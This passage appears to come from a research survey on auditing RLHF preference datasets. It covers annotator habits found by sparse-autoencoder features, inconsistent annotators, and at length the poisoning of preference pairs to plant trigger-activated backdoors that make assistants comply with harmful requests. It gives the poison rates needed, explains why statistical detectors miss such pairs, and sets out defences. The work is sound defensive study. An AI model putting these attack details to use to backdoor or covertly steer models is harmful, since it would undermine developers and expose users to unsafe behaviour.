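Movva and colleagues developed a method for this called WIMHF, after the title of their paper, *What's In My Human Feedback?* It starts from difference vectors. A person can't read anything from their numbers, so WIMHF trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each vector from a few features:

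v ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Here v is the difference vector, each d is a direction the network learns, and each z is the amount of that direction in the pair. The network sets most of the z values to 0 and keeps an average of four per pair, on the assumption that two responses usually differ in only a few ways that a person could name. Training minimizes the error of the whole sum plus the error of a shorter sum over the first eight features, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features.

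The values can be negative. For example, a feature for emojis would be positive if response A has more of them, negative if response B does, and 0 if both have the same number.

GPT-5 then describes each feature. It reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and writes a short phrase for what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. To check each phrase, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and answers +1 if the phrase fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The phrase's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the phrase with the highest fidelity for each feature and drops the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

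On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with the 32 embedding coordinates that varied most, 12.7 passed, and when they used principal components, 4.9 passed.

The test is lenient, though. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 passes. The mean fidelity was only 0.33. The phrases are rough labels, and the researchers recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a phrase.

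Finally, WIMHF uses logistic regression to test whether each feature predicts the labels:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ))),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ separates a preference for, say, detailed examples from a preference for longer responses. It also keeps the length preference itself off the list of findings, so an auditor who wants to see it should run the regression without ℓ as well.

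The results are easier to read as changes in win rate. WIMHF compares A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature with its predicted win rate when B has more, holding the difference in length fixed. Since the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%, not that the win rate falls from 50% to 19%.

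### Measurable and expressed preferences

The autoencoder's features that describe how a dataset's paired responses differ are its measurable preferences. The features that predict which response annotators choose are its expressed preferences.

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the habits they found:

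| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type (Markdown) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
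| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

LMArena voters and HH-RLHF annotators lean in opposite directions on unsafe requests. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had refused and the other had often written something toxic or sexual, and voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. (A later experiment, in which the researchers reversed such labels, made a reward model safer.)

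Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so its features don't exactly match those of another dataset. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose 12 general features and used GPT-5 mini to detect them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters also liked an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature tested. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model. If they don't check for opposite habits first, those habits may cancel out, or the reward model may learn to switch between them depending on the kind of prompt.

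The list for a dataset may still omit habits that matter. Averaged over the datasets, the features predicted labels with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The difference was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), where the features accounted for only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Even the full embeddings reached only about 0.65 on HH-RLHF, which suggests that most of the information the features lacked was already missing from the autoencoder's input.

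Some evidence suggests that the features reflect people's actual reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used those explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The difference is clear, but the match rate for inactive features suggests that many of the feature descriptions are broad or that the model accepted loose matches.

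An accurate description can also mislead. The −34 points for sustainability may simply reflect a dislike of environmental advice that users hadn't asked for. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying secondhand for the sake of the planet. Another user asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. A reader who saw only the number could conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, but 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

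Annotators had good reason to reject answers that mentioned sustainability where it was irrelevant, but together these pairs could teach a reward model to penalize any mention of the topic, even in answers to people who ask about it. A developer could try to prevent this by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

HH-RLHF has a similar problem with uncertainty. Annotators may have wanted a useful answer whenever one was possible, but a reward model could learn to prefer confident answers even when nobody knows the answer.

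### A coverage gap that shows before anyone labels

The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the labels, so an auditor can study which preferences the dataset can measure before paying annotators. A comparison of PRISM with Community Alignment shows how this could be useful. Both projects used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about values, but the responses people could choose between were very different.

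In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For example, some responses to a question about abortion give substantive information, while others decline to discuss it. In Community Alignment, responses differ more in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options, practical steps or a change of mindset, and optimism or criticism. A feature for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority is active in 20% of Community Alignment pairs, but none of the 23 features that Movva and colleagues could describe in PRISM is about traditional values.

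They think the difference probably comes from how each project generated its responses, since only Community Alignment prompted its model for diverse values. The two datasets also differ in their models and topics, so comparing them can't prove this explanation. But the explanation is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models trained on relabeled PRISM responses hardly moved toward the target values.

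A developer could generate responses to a few thousand prompts in two ways, run the first part of WIMHF on each set, and choose a generation method before collecting any labels. The developer would still need to know which contrasts to look for, because WIMHF lists only the differences present in the responses.

A contrast can also be too rare to get one of the 32 features. Raising the number of features to 128 increased the count of distinct, describable ones in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, though label prediction didn't improve on average across the datasets. An auditor looking for gaps may prefer the longer list. For one particular contrast, having a language model search the pairs directly is probably easier.

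### Turning labels into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes habits as written principles, without using difference vectors. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) that a language model uses to judge responses. The inverse method starts from the annotators' choices and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices as accurately as possible.

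A language model first reads one labeled pair at a time and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The algorithm groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. For each remaining principle, a language model then votes for one response in each pair or marks the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm drops principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

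To test the method on preferences that a language model doesn't share, the researchers reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own, and with 66% when given principles derived from 65 other reversed pairs.

With the original labels, however, the principles didn't improve agreement, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. An auditor therefore can't use overall agreement to find habits that people and language models share, but the votes for individual principles are more useful. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand the ones that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs.

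| Principle: choose the response that... | LMArena: correct votes (pairs where it applies) | PRISM: correct votes (pairs where it applies) |
|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |

The result for numbered lists on LMArena is close to WIMHF's result for Markdown, where a change of 19 points means a win rate of about 59.5%. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods work so differently, although Findeis and colleagues didn't control for length.

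Movva and colleagues also compared the methods directly, using the top ten features from each on each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21, so each method found something the other missed. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset, but did not capture LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. They also tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. WIMHF's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would be more convincing.

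Written principles have an advantage when there are few pairs. Findeis and colleagues had only 30 relevant pairs for one group of PRISM participants, and the resulting principles suggested that the group liked a particular model because its answers were concise. This is still a hypothesis because they had too few pairs to test it on new data.

The same labels can also support several lists of principles equally well. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick the list that best supports a prejudice about a demographic group. Neither method shows why annotators made their choices, but this matters less for an audit because a reward model can learn a pattern whether or not annotators intended it.

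### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some labels may not reflect any preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He called these answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but answered anyway. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when people compare AI responses.

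They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Measurement artifacts come from confusion about the task or from different readings of a word such as "helpful".

Annotators who have no opinion may choose the longer response or the one on the left rather than choosing at random. If many annotators share such a habit, the dataset will contain a pattern that doesn't reflect anyone's preference.

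The paper is mainly an argument but includes some measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one participant had rated nearly identical material twice. They report that the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and the same model had written both in only 44.

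Those 44 cases are better evidence. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

These classifications depend on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. The researchers counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. PRISM participants often rated several responses side by side, so a score may also have depended on the other responses. Since the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

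### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of harm labels. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They rated single prompts, so the result doesn't directly measure preferences between responses.

The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

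inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that person's ratings chosen at random.

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. Annotators with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half instead of everyone flipped the label for a reported 18.6% of prompts.

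This measurement is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, but it isn't clear how these counts lead to 18.6%. The paper also doesn't report what happens with a randomly chosen half, so some flips could be due to chance in prompts that divide people.

A high ratio may reflect careful judgment rather than a lack of opinion. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have a high ratio, while one who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will have a low one. Leaving out people with high ratios could remove some careful judges and make the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

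A more direct test compared each person's ratings of prompts that one of the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100, then rated a reworded version 0. The test covered only three pairs of prompts, so the percentage may not generalize.

The researchers haven't tested the paper's recommendations for future datasets. The cheapest is to show annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 others. At 50 cents per annotation, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations would cost $250. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so at a 5% rate each person has to label 300 to 400 items. Even with 20 repeats, if someone's true rate of agreement with their own earlier choices is 80%, the estimate of that rate would have a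 standard error of about 9 percentage points. Pooling the repeats across annotators would give a better estimate of how reliable annotations are for a given kind of prompt.

Showing annotators the same two responses in reverse order would reveal who favors one side of the screen, and rewording a prompt would reveal unstable judgments. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass these checks, and finding that out may require asking them how they interpret the word.

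### Annotators under strain

Annotators may also share a habit because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data. Most of the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes from content moderation, a related job, and little is known about people who compare responses.

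Their calculation shows why such an effect would survive averaging. If strain affects a share f of the labels and changes the chance of choosing a response by δ, the overall chance moves from p to

p + fδ.

Suppose people would normally be evenly divided between two responses, but strain affects 20% of labels and, in those cases, makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%, and the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of the shifted gap.

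Shared conditions also make annotators' choices more alike, so their labels contain less independent evidence. If 1,000 annotators each label one pair, work in groups of 200, and have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels provide only about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. WIMHF may also overstate statistical significance if its regression treats every pair as independent. If a few workers supplied most of the labels in a dataset, a significant habit may belong to just those workers.

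Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires each annotator's work history, which public datasets usually lack. A developer who has annotator IDs and timestamps could check whether annotators' choices drift during a session, and whether the drift is larger after a run of distressing prompts. The comparison would have to account for changes in topic and instructions.

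The planned pilot study would instead measure emotional language in responses from three versions of one open model. It could show whether the measures work, but not whether strained annotators caused any of the emotional language.

*It's Up to Interpretation* comes closest to an experiment, using language models as annotators. Different emotional states led the models to different preferences, and the usual measures of agreement couldn't distinguish this pattern from random noise. Whether people's preferences shift in the same way is unknown.

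### Artifact or legitimate preference

An auditor can rarely tell from a description of a habit whether it is an annotator artifact. Changing how the data are collected can help. To study the preference for Markdown, for example, an auditor could show some pairs again with the formatting removed. If people then choose differently, the formatting influenced them, but their preference isn't necessarily an artifact. One Community Alignment annotator explained that a list made a bike route easier to follow, which is a good reason to prefer the list.

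It also helps to know how widely people share a habit. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between Community Alignment annotators. The preference for lists over prose varied most. They estimate that 18% of annotators lean toward prose, while only about 4% lean against concrete, practical suggestions. Learning a person's taste for lists or prose from up to 16 of their conversations improved predictions for their other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests a stable taste that a developer could leave to each user. The researchers would be more careful about personalizing political views, because that could create echo chambers.

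The votes against refusals on LMArena are harder to judge. Movva and colleagues call many of them misaligned, and some of their examples support that, including a vote for a sexual story about a woman and her dog. In another example, one model wrote a dark comedy in which the only survivor of a plane crash seems to have eaten the other passengers. The other model refused, and the voter preferred the story. Many people would agree with that voter. Both pairs are among those with the strongest refusal feature, so a rule based on that feature would treat them the same way.

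In practice, the developer decides which of these votes a reward model should learn from, either by setting a policy on what the assistant may write or by leaving the labels as they are. No statistic can determine the right choice. Findeis and colleagues advise people to check the principles against their own values before using them, but a developer's values may differ from those of the annotators and users. It would be sensible to also show the list of habits, with example pairs, to people outside the company. If the developer then overrides the annotators, the dataset's documentation should say so, because later readers will otherwise mistake the changed labels for the annotators' own choices.

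## Detecting deliberately poisoned pairs

Annotators who share a habit can mislead a reward model unintentionally, but someone who poisons a dataset has a reason to make the altered pairs look ordinary. Statistical detectors have mostly done badly against such pairs, so controlling how the data are collected may protect a developer better.

### What the attacks are for

Some attacks are meant to change a model's behavior on every prompt, for example by making an assistant write longer answers. Others plant a backdoor, so the model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it.

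Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal poisoned pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes attacks meant to make an assistant praise or criticize a chosen company or group. Reward models trained on a poisoned version of HH-RLHF picked the preferred response in 71.8% of clean test pairs, the same share as a model trained on the original data.

In *RLHFPoison* (2023), altering 5% of the pairs was enough to make an assistant write longer answers. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues studied backdoors that make an assistant comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They report that an attack has to alter at least 4% of the pairs if the assistant is trained with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. When they trained the assistant directly on the pairs with DPO, their most effective attack needed only 0.5%. An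 attack without a trigger could need as much as 25%.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number also mattered most when they fine-tuned already trained models, but they didn't test preference data.

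*PoisonBench*, a study of 22 models trained on poisoned preference data, reports that the effect grows log-linearly with the share of altered data. This may be compatible with the finding that the effect depends on the number of poisoned pairs, because in a dataset of fixed size a larger share is also a larger number. If the effect does depend on the number, the same number of poisoned pairs would work just as well in a larger dataset, where they make up a smaller share.

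### Three detectors from image classification

Researchers have developed many poison detectors for image classifiers. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three of the ideas behind them on 42,537 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, after poisoning 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100.

The spectral signatures method depends on poisoned items being separated from clean ones in the model's last-layer embeddings. A classifier with a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so its last layer should represent the trigger strongly. The auditor computes every item's embedding, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and removes the items farthest along it.

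This can only work if the poisons cause much of the variation. If a share ε of the items is shifted by a distance Δ, the variance in that direction rises by

ε(1 − ε)Δ².

Suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in their most variable direction and hardly vary in the direction of the shift. The shift must then exceed 4.6 to become the largest source of variation if 5% of the items are poisoned, and 14.2 if 0.5% are. In text, differences in topic or length may well be larger than any effect of the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no separation between poisoned and clean pairs, even though the backdoor worked.

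*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) points out that the auditor also has to guess how many items are poisoned to decide how many to remove. In its tests on code-completion models, catching 80% of the poisoned items from one attack required removing 60% of the training data, while removing 60% at random would have caught 60% of the poisoned items.

Gradient clustering assumes that effective poisons push the model in an unusual direction early in training, so their gradients form small, isolated clusters. Pathmanathan and colleagues sorted the last-layer gradients into five or ten clusters after the second, third and fourth epochs. The clusters that consisted mostly of poisons contained only one to five pairs each, so dropping them would have left almost all the poisons in the dataset.

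Removing high-loss pairs works only if the model learns the pattern in the clean majority and predicts the poisoned labels badly. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss and missed most of the poisoned pairs in each of the three attacks they tried. When they removed low-loss pairs instead, they caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs from one attack but still missed most of those from the other two. A model trained on the poisoned pairs may have learned to predict their labels, especially if a trigger marks those pairs. An auditor wouldn't know in advance whether to check the high-loss or the low-loss pairs.

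This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because Pathmanathan and colleagues trained their models with DPO and took the embeddings, gradients and losses from those models. A reward model reduces each response to one number, as an image classifier reduces a picture to a few scores, so its last layer might separate poisoned pairs from clean ones more clearly, or it might do no better.

In a small test, *RLHFPoison* dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss before reward modeling. This weakened the attack's effect on response length, but the final assistant became more harmful, presumably because the filter had removed some pairs that taught the model to be safe.

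Gradients can reveal poisons in other kinds of data. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for poisons in question-answering data. They computed a gradient for each example at the model's output layer and applied a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in the gradient from fine detail. They kept only the broad patterns, sorted the examples into two clusters, and discarded the smaller one, which contained nearly all the poisons.

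But every poisoned answer in those tests led to the same kind of planted content, which gives the gradients something in common. Swapping a preference label adds no text to either response, so the gradients of swapped pairs may have much less in common. The method also always discards a cluster, which in a clean preference dataset could be all the pairs in Spanish.

### Why rare poisons defeat a mediocre detector

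In image generation, *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that reward-based detectors caught at most 8.6% of poisoned examples at a 5% false positive rate.

Suppose a detector had the same rates on the HH-RLHF pairs when 0.5% of them, or 212 of 42,537, are poisoned. By the base-rate formula, it would catch about 18 poisoned pairs and flag about 2,100 sound ones, for a precision near 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for picking pairs at random. The auditor would read over 2,000 pairs and still leave 194 poisoned ones in the dataset. These rates come from another setting, so a detector for text might do better or worse.

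A detector that caught 90% of the 212 poisons would need a false positive rate of 0.45% for half of the pairs it flagged to be poisons. If 250 poisons were hidden among 3 million votes, even a detector that caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 30,000 sound votes along with 225 poisons.

Looking for groups of poisoned pairs may work better, since a lone poisoned pair has a witness value of only about 1/n, but pairs with the same trigger share a phrase. Suppose a phrase appears in 212 prompts, and a trial model that has never seen the phrase normally agrees with 70% of labels. It should agree with about 148 of the 212. If someone swapped all 212 labels, it would agree with only about 64, almost 13 standard deviations below the expected number. That gap would stand out even if the auditor tested thousands of phrases.

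Someone would still have to read the pairs, because a phrase like "in one sentence" might also change which responses win, for good reason. Searching for phrases would also miss an attack that doesn't use a trigger.

### What sparse autoencoders add

WIMHF applies a sparse autoencoder to difference vectors, but the same method can also break down a reward model's internal activations. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to rank preference pairs by how strongly their labels favor safety.

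The researchers trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations and looked for features that were much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 highest-rated. Some of these features indicate safe behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, and others indicate unsafe behavior.

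A response's safety value is the total activation of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features, divided by its length in tokens. The score for a pair is

safety value of the chosen response − safety value of the rejected response.

If the chosen response has a value of 0.2 and the rejected one −0.2, the pair scores 0.4. Swapping the label changes the score to −0.4, so a swapped pair should move toward the bottom of the ranking if its responses clearly differ in safety.

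Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Pairs removed | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30% | 94.86% |
| Random 4% | 92.97% | 94.32% |
| 4% chosen by a reward model's scores | 92.84% | 94.46% |
| 4% with the lowest SAFER scores | 94.20% | 96.46% |

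The gains are small. When the researchers removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs at random, the 1B model's accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.0%, so some of its 1.9-point improvement could be noise. In the main results, removing pairs by SAFER score beat removing them at random at every removal level and for both models. However, the paper gives two figures for the 1B model after removing 8% (93.38% and 92.86%), so small differences are weak evidence.

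These pairs came from the original datasets, and the researchers planted none of them. The test therefore shows that the score can find pairs that make a reward model less safe, but not how many planted pairs it would catch. The score would miss a poison meant to promote a product, because all 32 features are about safety.

In a separate experiment, 5% of the labels were altered to damage safety. The 1B model's safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, while its accuracy on general chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. A developer who checked only general chat would have missed the attack, so testing each important behavior separately makes sense.

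*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, but to detect unstable preferences. A reward model's preference is unstable if a small change that shouldn't matter reverses it. The change might be a paraphrase, an added sentence calling a response safe, or a backdoor trigger. One of the four reward models in the study already had a backdoor from training on data with 10% poisoned examples.

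The researchers took HH-RLHF test pairs that this model had ranked correctly and added the trigger to the prompts. They trained a classifier to distinguish the pairs with reversed preferences from the original ones, based on how the two responses' features differed. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time with autoencoder features and 54.3% with the raw activations.

That is a large improvement, but the classifier detects unstable scores while someone is using a poisoned model, rather than finding the training pairs that caused the backdoor. It was also trained on examples with the trigger, which an auditor checking an unfamiliar dataset won't have. An auditor could perhaps train a trial reward model and search the training pairs for the same unusual features, but the study doesn't test this.

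The study also tested repairing the model by suppressing the features that the trigger activated most. This restored the correct preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs, and 95.6% of the ordinary pairs stayed correct. A developer who discovers a trigger late may therefore be able to limit the damage without retraining, but would have to know which features to suppress.

### Limiting the damage without finding the poisons

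A developer can also try to reduce the harm poisoned pairs could do without identifying them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact that swapping a label changes a pair's gradient by a fixed amount when the model's features are fixed.

In a linear reward model, swapping a pair's label changes its gradient from −(1 − p)d to pd, where d is the difference vector and p is the probability of the original choice. The gradient always changes by d, whatever the model has learned, so the length of d shows how much a swap could matter.

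The simplest version of the defense assumes the attacker swapped at most K labels, and removes the K pairs with the longest difference vectors. A softer version keeps every pair but gives those K pairs less weight.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, K is 50, and a pair's impact is how much swapping its label would change its gradient. If the 50 largest impacts average 0.15, swapping those labels would shift the average gradient by up to 0.00075. If those 50 pairs are trimmed and the next largest impact is 0.10, swapping 50 of the remaining labels would shift it by at most about 0.0005.

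But trimming also removes sound pairs. By the paper's general formula, removing them could shift the gradient by up to another 0.00125, for a total of 0.00175, which is more than the attack could cause without trimming. These are worst cases, and the true shift may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. In experiments on three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the swapped labels were concentrated in the high-impact pairs.

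### Records, prompt checks and limits on annotators

Provenance records show where each item came from. For a preference pair, they could include who wrote the prompt, which model produced each response, who chose between the responses, and when. Developers can use these records to exclude sources they don't trust and, if they find a poisoned pair, to check everything else from the same source. The records don't show that a pair is sound, however.

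*Best-of-Venom* recommends getting reward-model data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the assistant's fine-tuning data. The paper gives some evidence for this. When only the assistant had trained on poisoned data, a clean reward model rarely picked responses with the planted opinion, unless most of the available responses contained it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) discusses trusted sources for pretraining text, but concludes that nobody can guarantee clean data and that monitoring a deployed system's actions is more practical. Preference datasets are far smaller than web crawls, so recording the source of every pair should be much easier.

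An auditor can't check whether one person supplied most of the suspicious labels unless the dataset identifies its annotators, and public datasets often don't. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), MultiPref identifies its annotators but HelpSteer2 doesn't. Developers may also choose to do little filtering. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that HH-RLHF's developers banned a few workers for very poor data but didn't otherwise filter workers by agreement or label quality, partly because they valued diversity.

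Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking that nobody has altered the prompts. A developer could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each prompt when a user submits it, then compare it with the fingerprint of the prompt in the training data. Any change, even one added word, would produce a different fingerprint. In their experiments, removing the trigger raised the share of pairs an attacker might need to poison from 0.5% to as much as 25%, or from about 200 pairs to over 10,000.

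The advantage is smaller for other goals, since *RLHFPoison* made answers longer by altering only 5% of the pairs. The check also doesn't help if the attacker wrote the prompt, which is possible in HH-RLHF and LMArena because their workers and visitors all write their own prompts.

Limiting how many pairs each annotator can label helps against both kinds of attack. About 20 workers supplied 80% of the early HH-RLHF data, or 4% each on average, so a single dishonest worker could have altered as many pairs as the backdoor attacks through a reward model required. With a limit of 0.1% per person, the same attack would take at least 40 people, or one person with 40 accounts, so the developer also has to verify identities. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, the limit should be a fixed number of pairs, because 0.1% of a dataset of 3 million is still 3,000.

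Collecting several labels for each pair also makes an attack harder. Suppose a dishonest group supplies 4% of all labels, spread randomly across pairs, and each pair is decided by a majority of three annotators. The group has a majority on about 0.5% of pairs. It has exactly one vote on another 11%, and that vote decides the outcome if the two honest annotators disagree. If they disagree 37% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, the group decides another 4% of pairs. Voting would protect clear comparisons much better than contested ones. It also triples the labeling cost, so a developer might reserve it for prompts about safety.

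## What changes when flagged pairs are removed or relabeled

The most direct test of an audit is to remove or relabel the pairs it flagged, change nothing else, and retrain. The developer then compares the retrained model with one trained after the same change to an equal number of random pairs.

The random control matters because removing pairs also shortens training, and two training runs rarely produce identical models anyway. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised one assistant's win rate by 10.7 points by filtering out half of the pairs, but removing 40% of the pairs at random raised it by 4.5 points. For relabeling, random flips are a weak control because most of them make a correct label wrong, so deleting the flagged pairs is a stronger one.

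Even a good audit may improve a reward model's accuracy only slightly. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs are wrong, and an auditor removes 10,000 flagged pairs, 40% of which are mislabeled. The error rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, while random removal would leave it at about 10%. A test with a few hundred pairs could easily miss the resulting change in accuracy.

Lin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* all used a random control. When Shi and colleagues removed unsafe-looking pairs, safety accuracy improved by less than two points. Movva and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used other comparisons.

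| Study | Change | Model retrained | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Flip up to 1,000 flagged labels | Reward model | Original labels |
| *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* | Remove the most harmful pairs | Reward model | Random removal, a simpler influence estimate |
| Shi and colleagues | Remove the least safe pairs | Reward model | Random removal, removal by reward score |
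| Lin and colleagues | Remove pairs with similar scores | Reward model and assistant | Random removal |
| Pan and colleagues | Leave out inconsistent items during training | Reward model and assistant | Ordinary training, other methods for noisy labels |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Remove pairs whose label a reward model disputes | Assistant | Unfiltered data |

### Reward models

The largest effect comes from the Arena votes, which tended to go against refusals. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must score the best of four responses highest.

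With the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels flipped, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy in other areas, including math and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

The lack of a random control matters less here than it usually would. Random flips could at best remove the votes' effect on the model's safety preferences, and a model with no such preferences would score about 25%. Reaching 46.2% requires labels that favor safer responses. It would still be useful to know how much of the gain would come from deleting the 1,000 pairs instead of flipping them.

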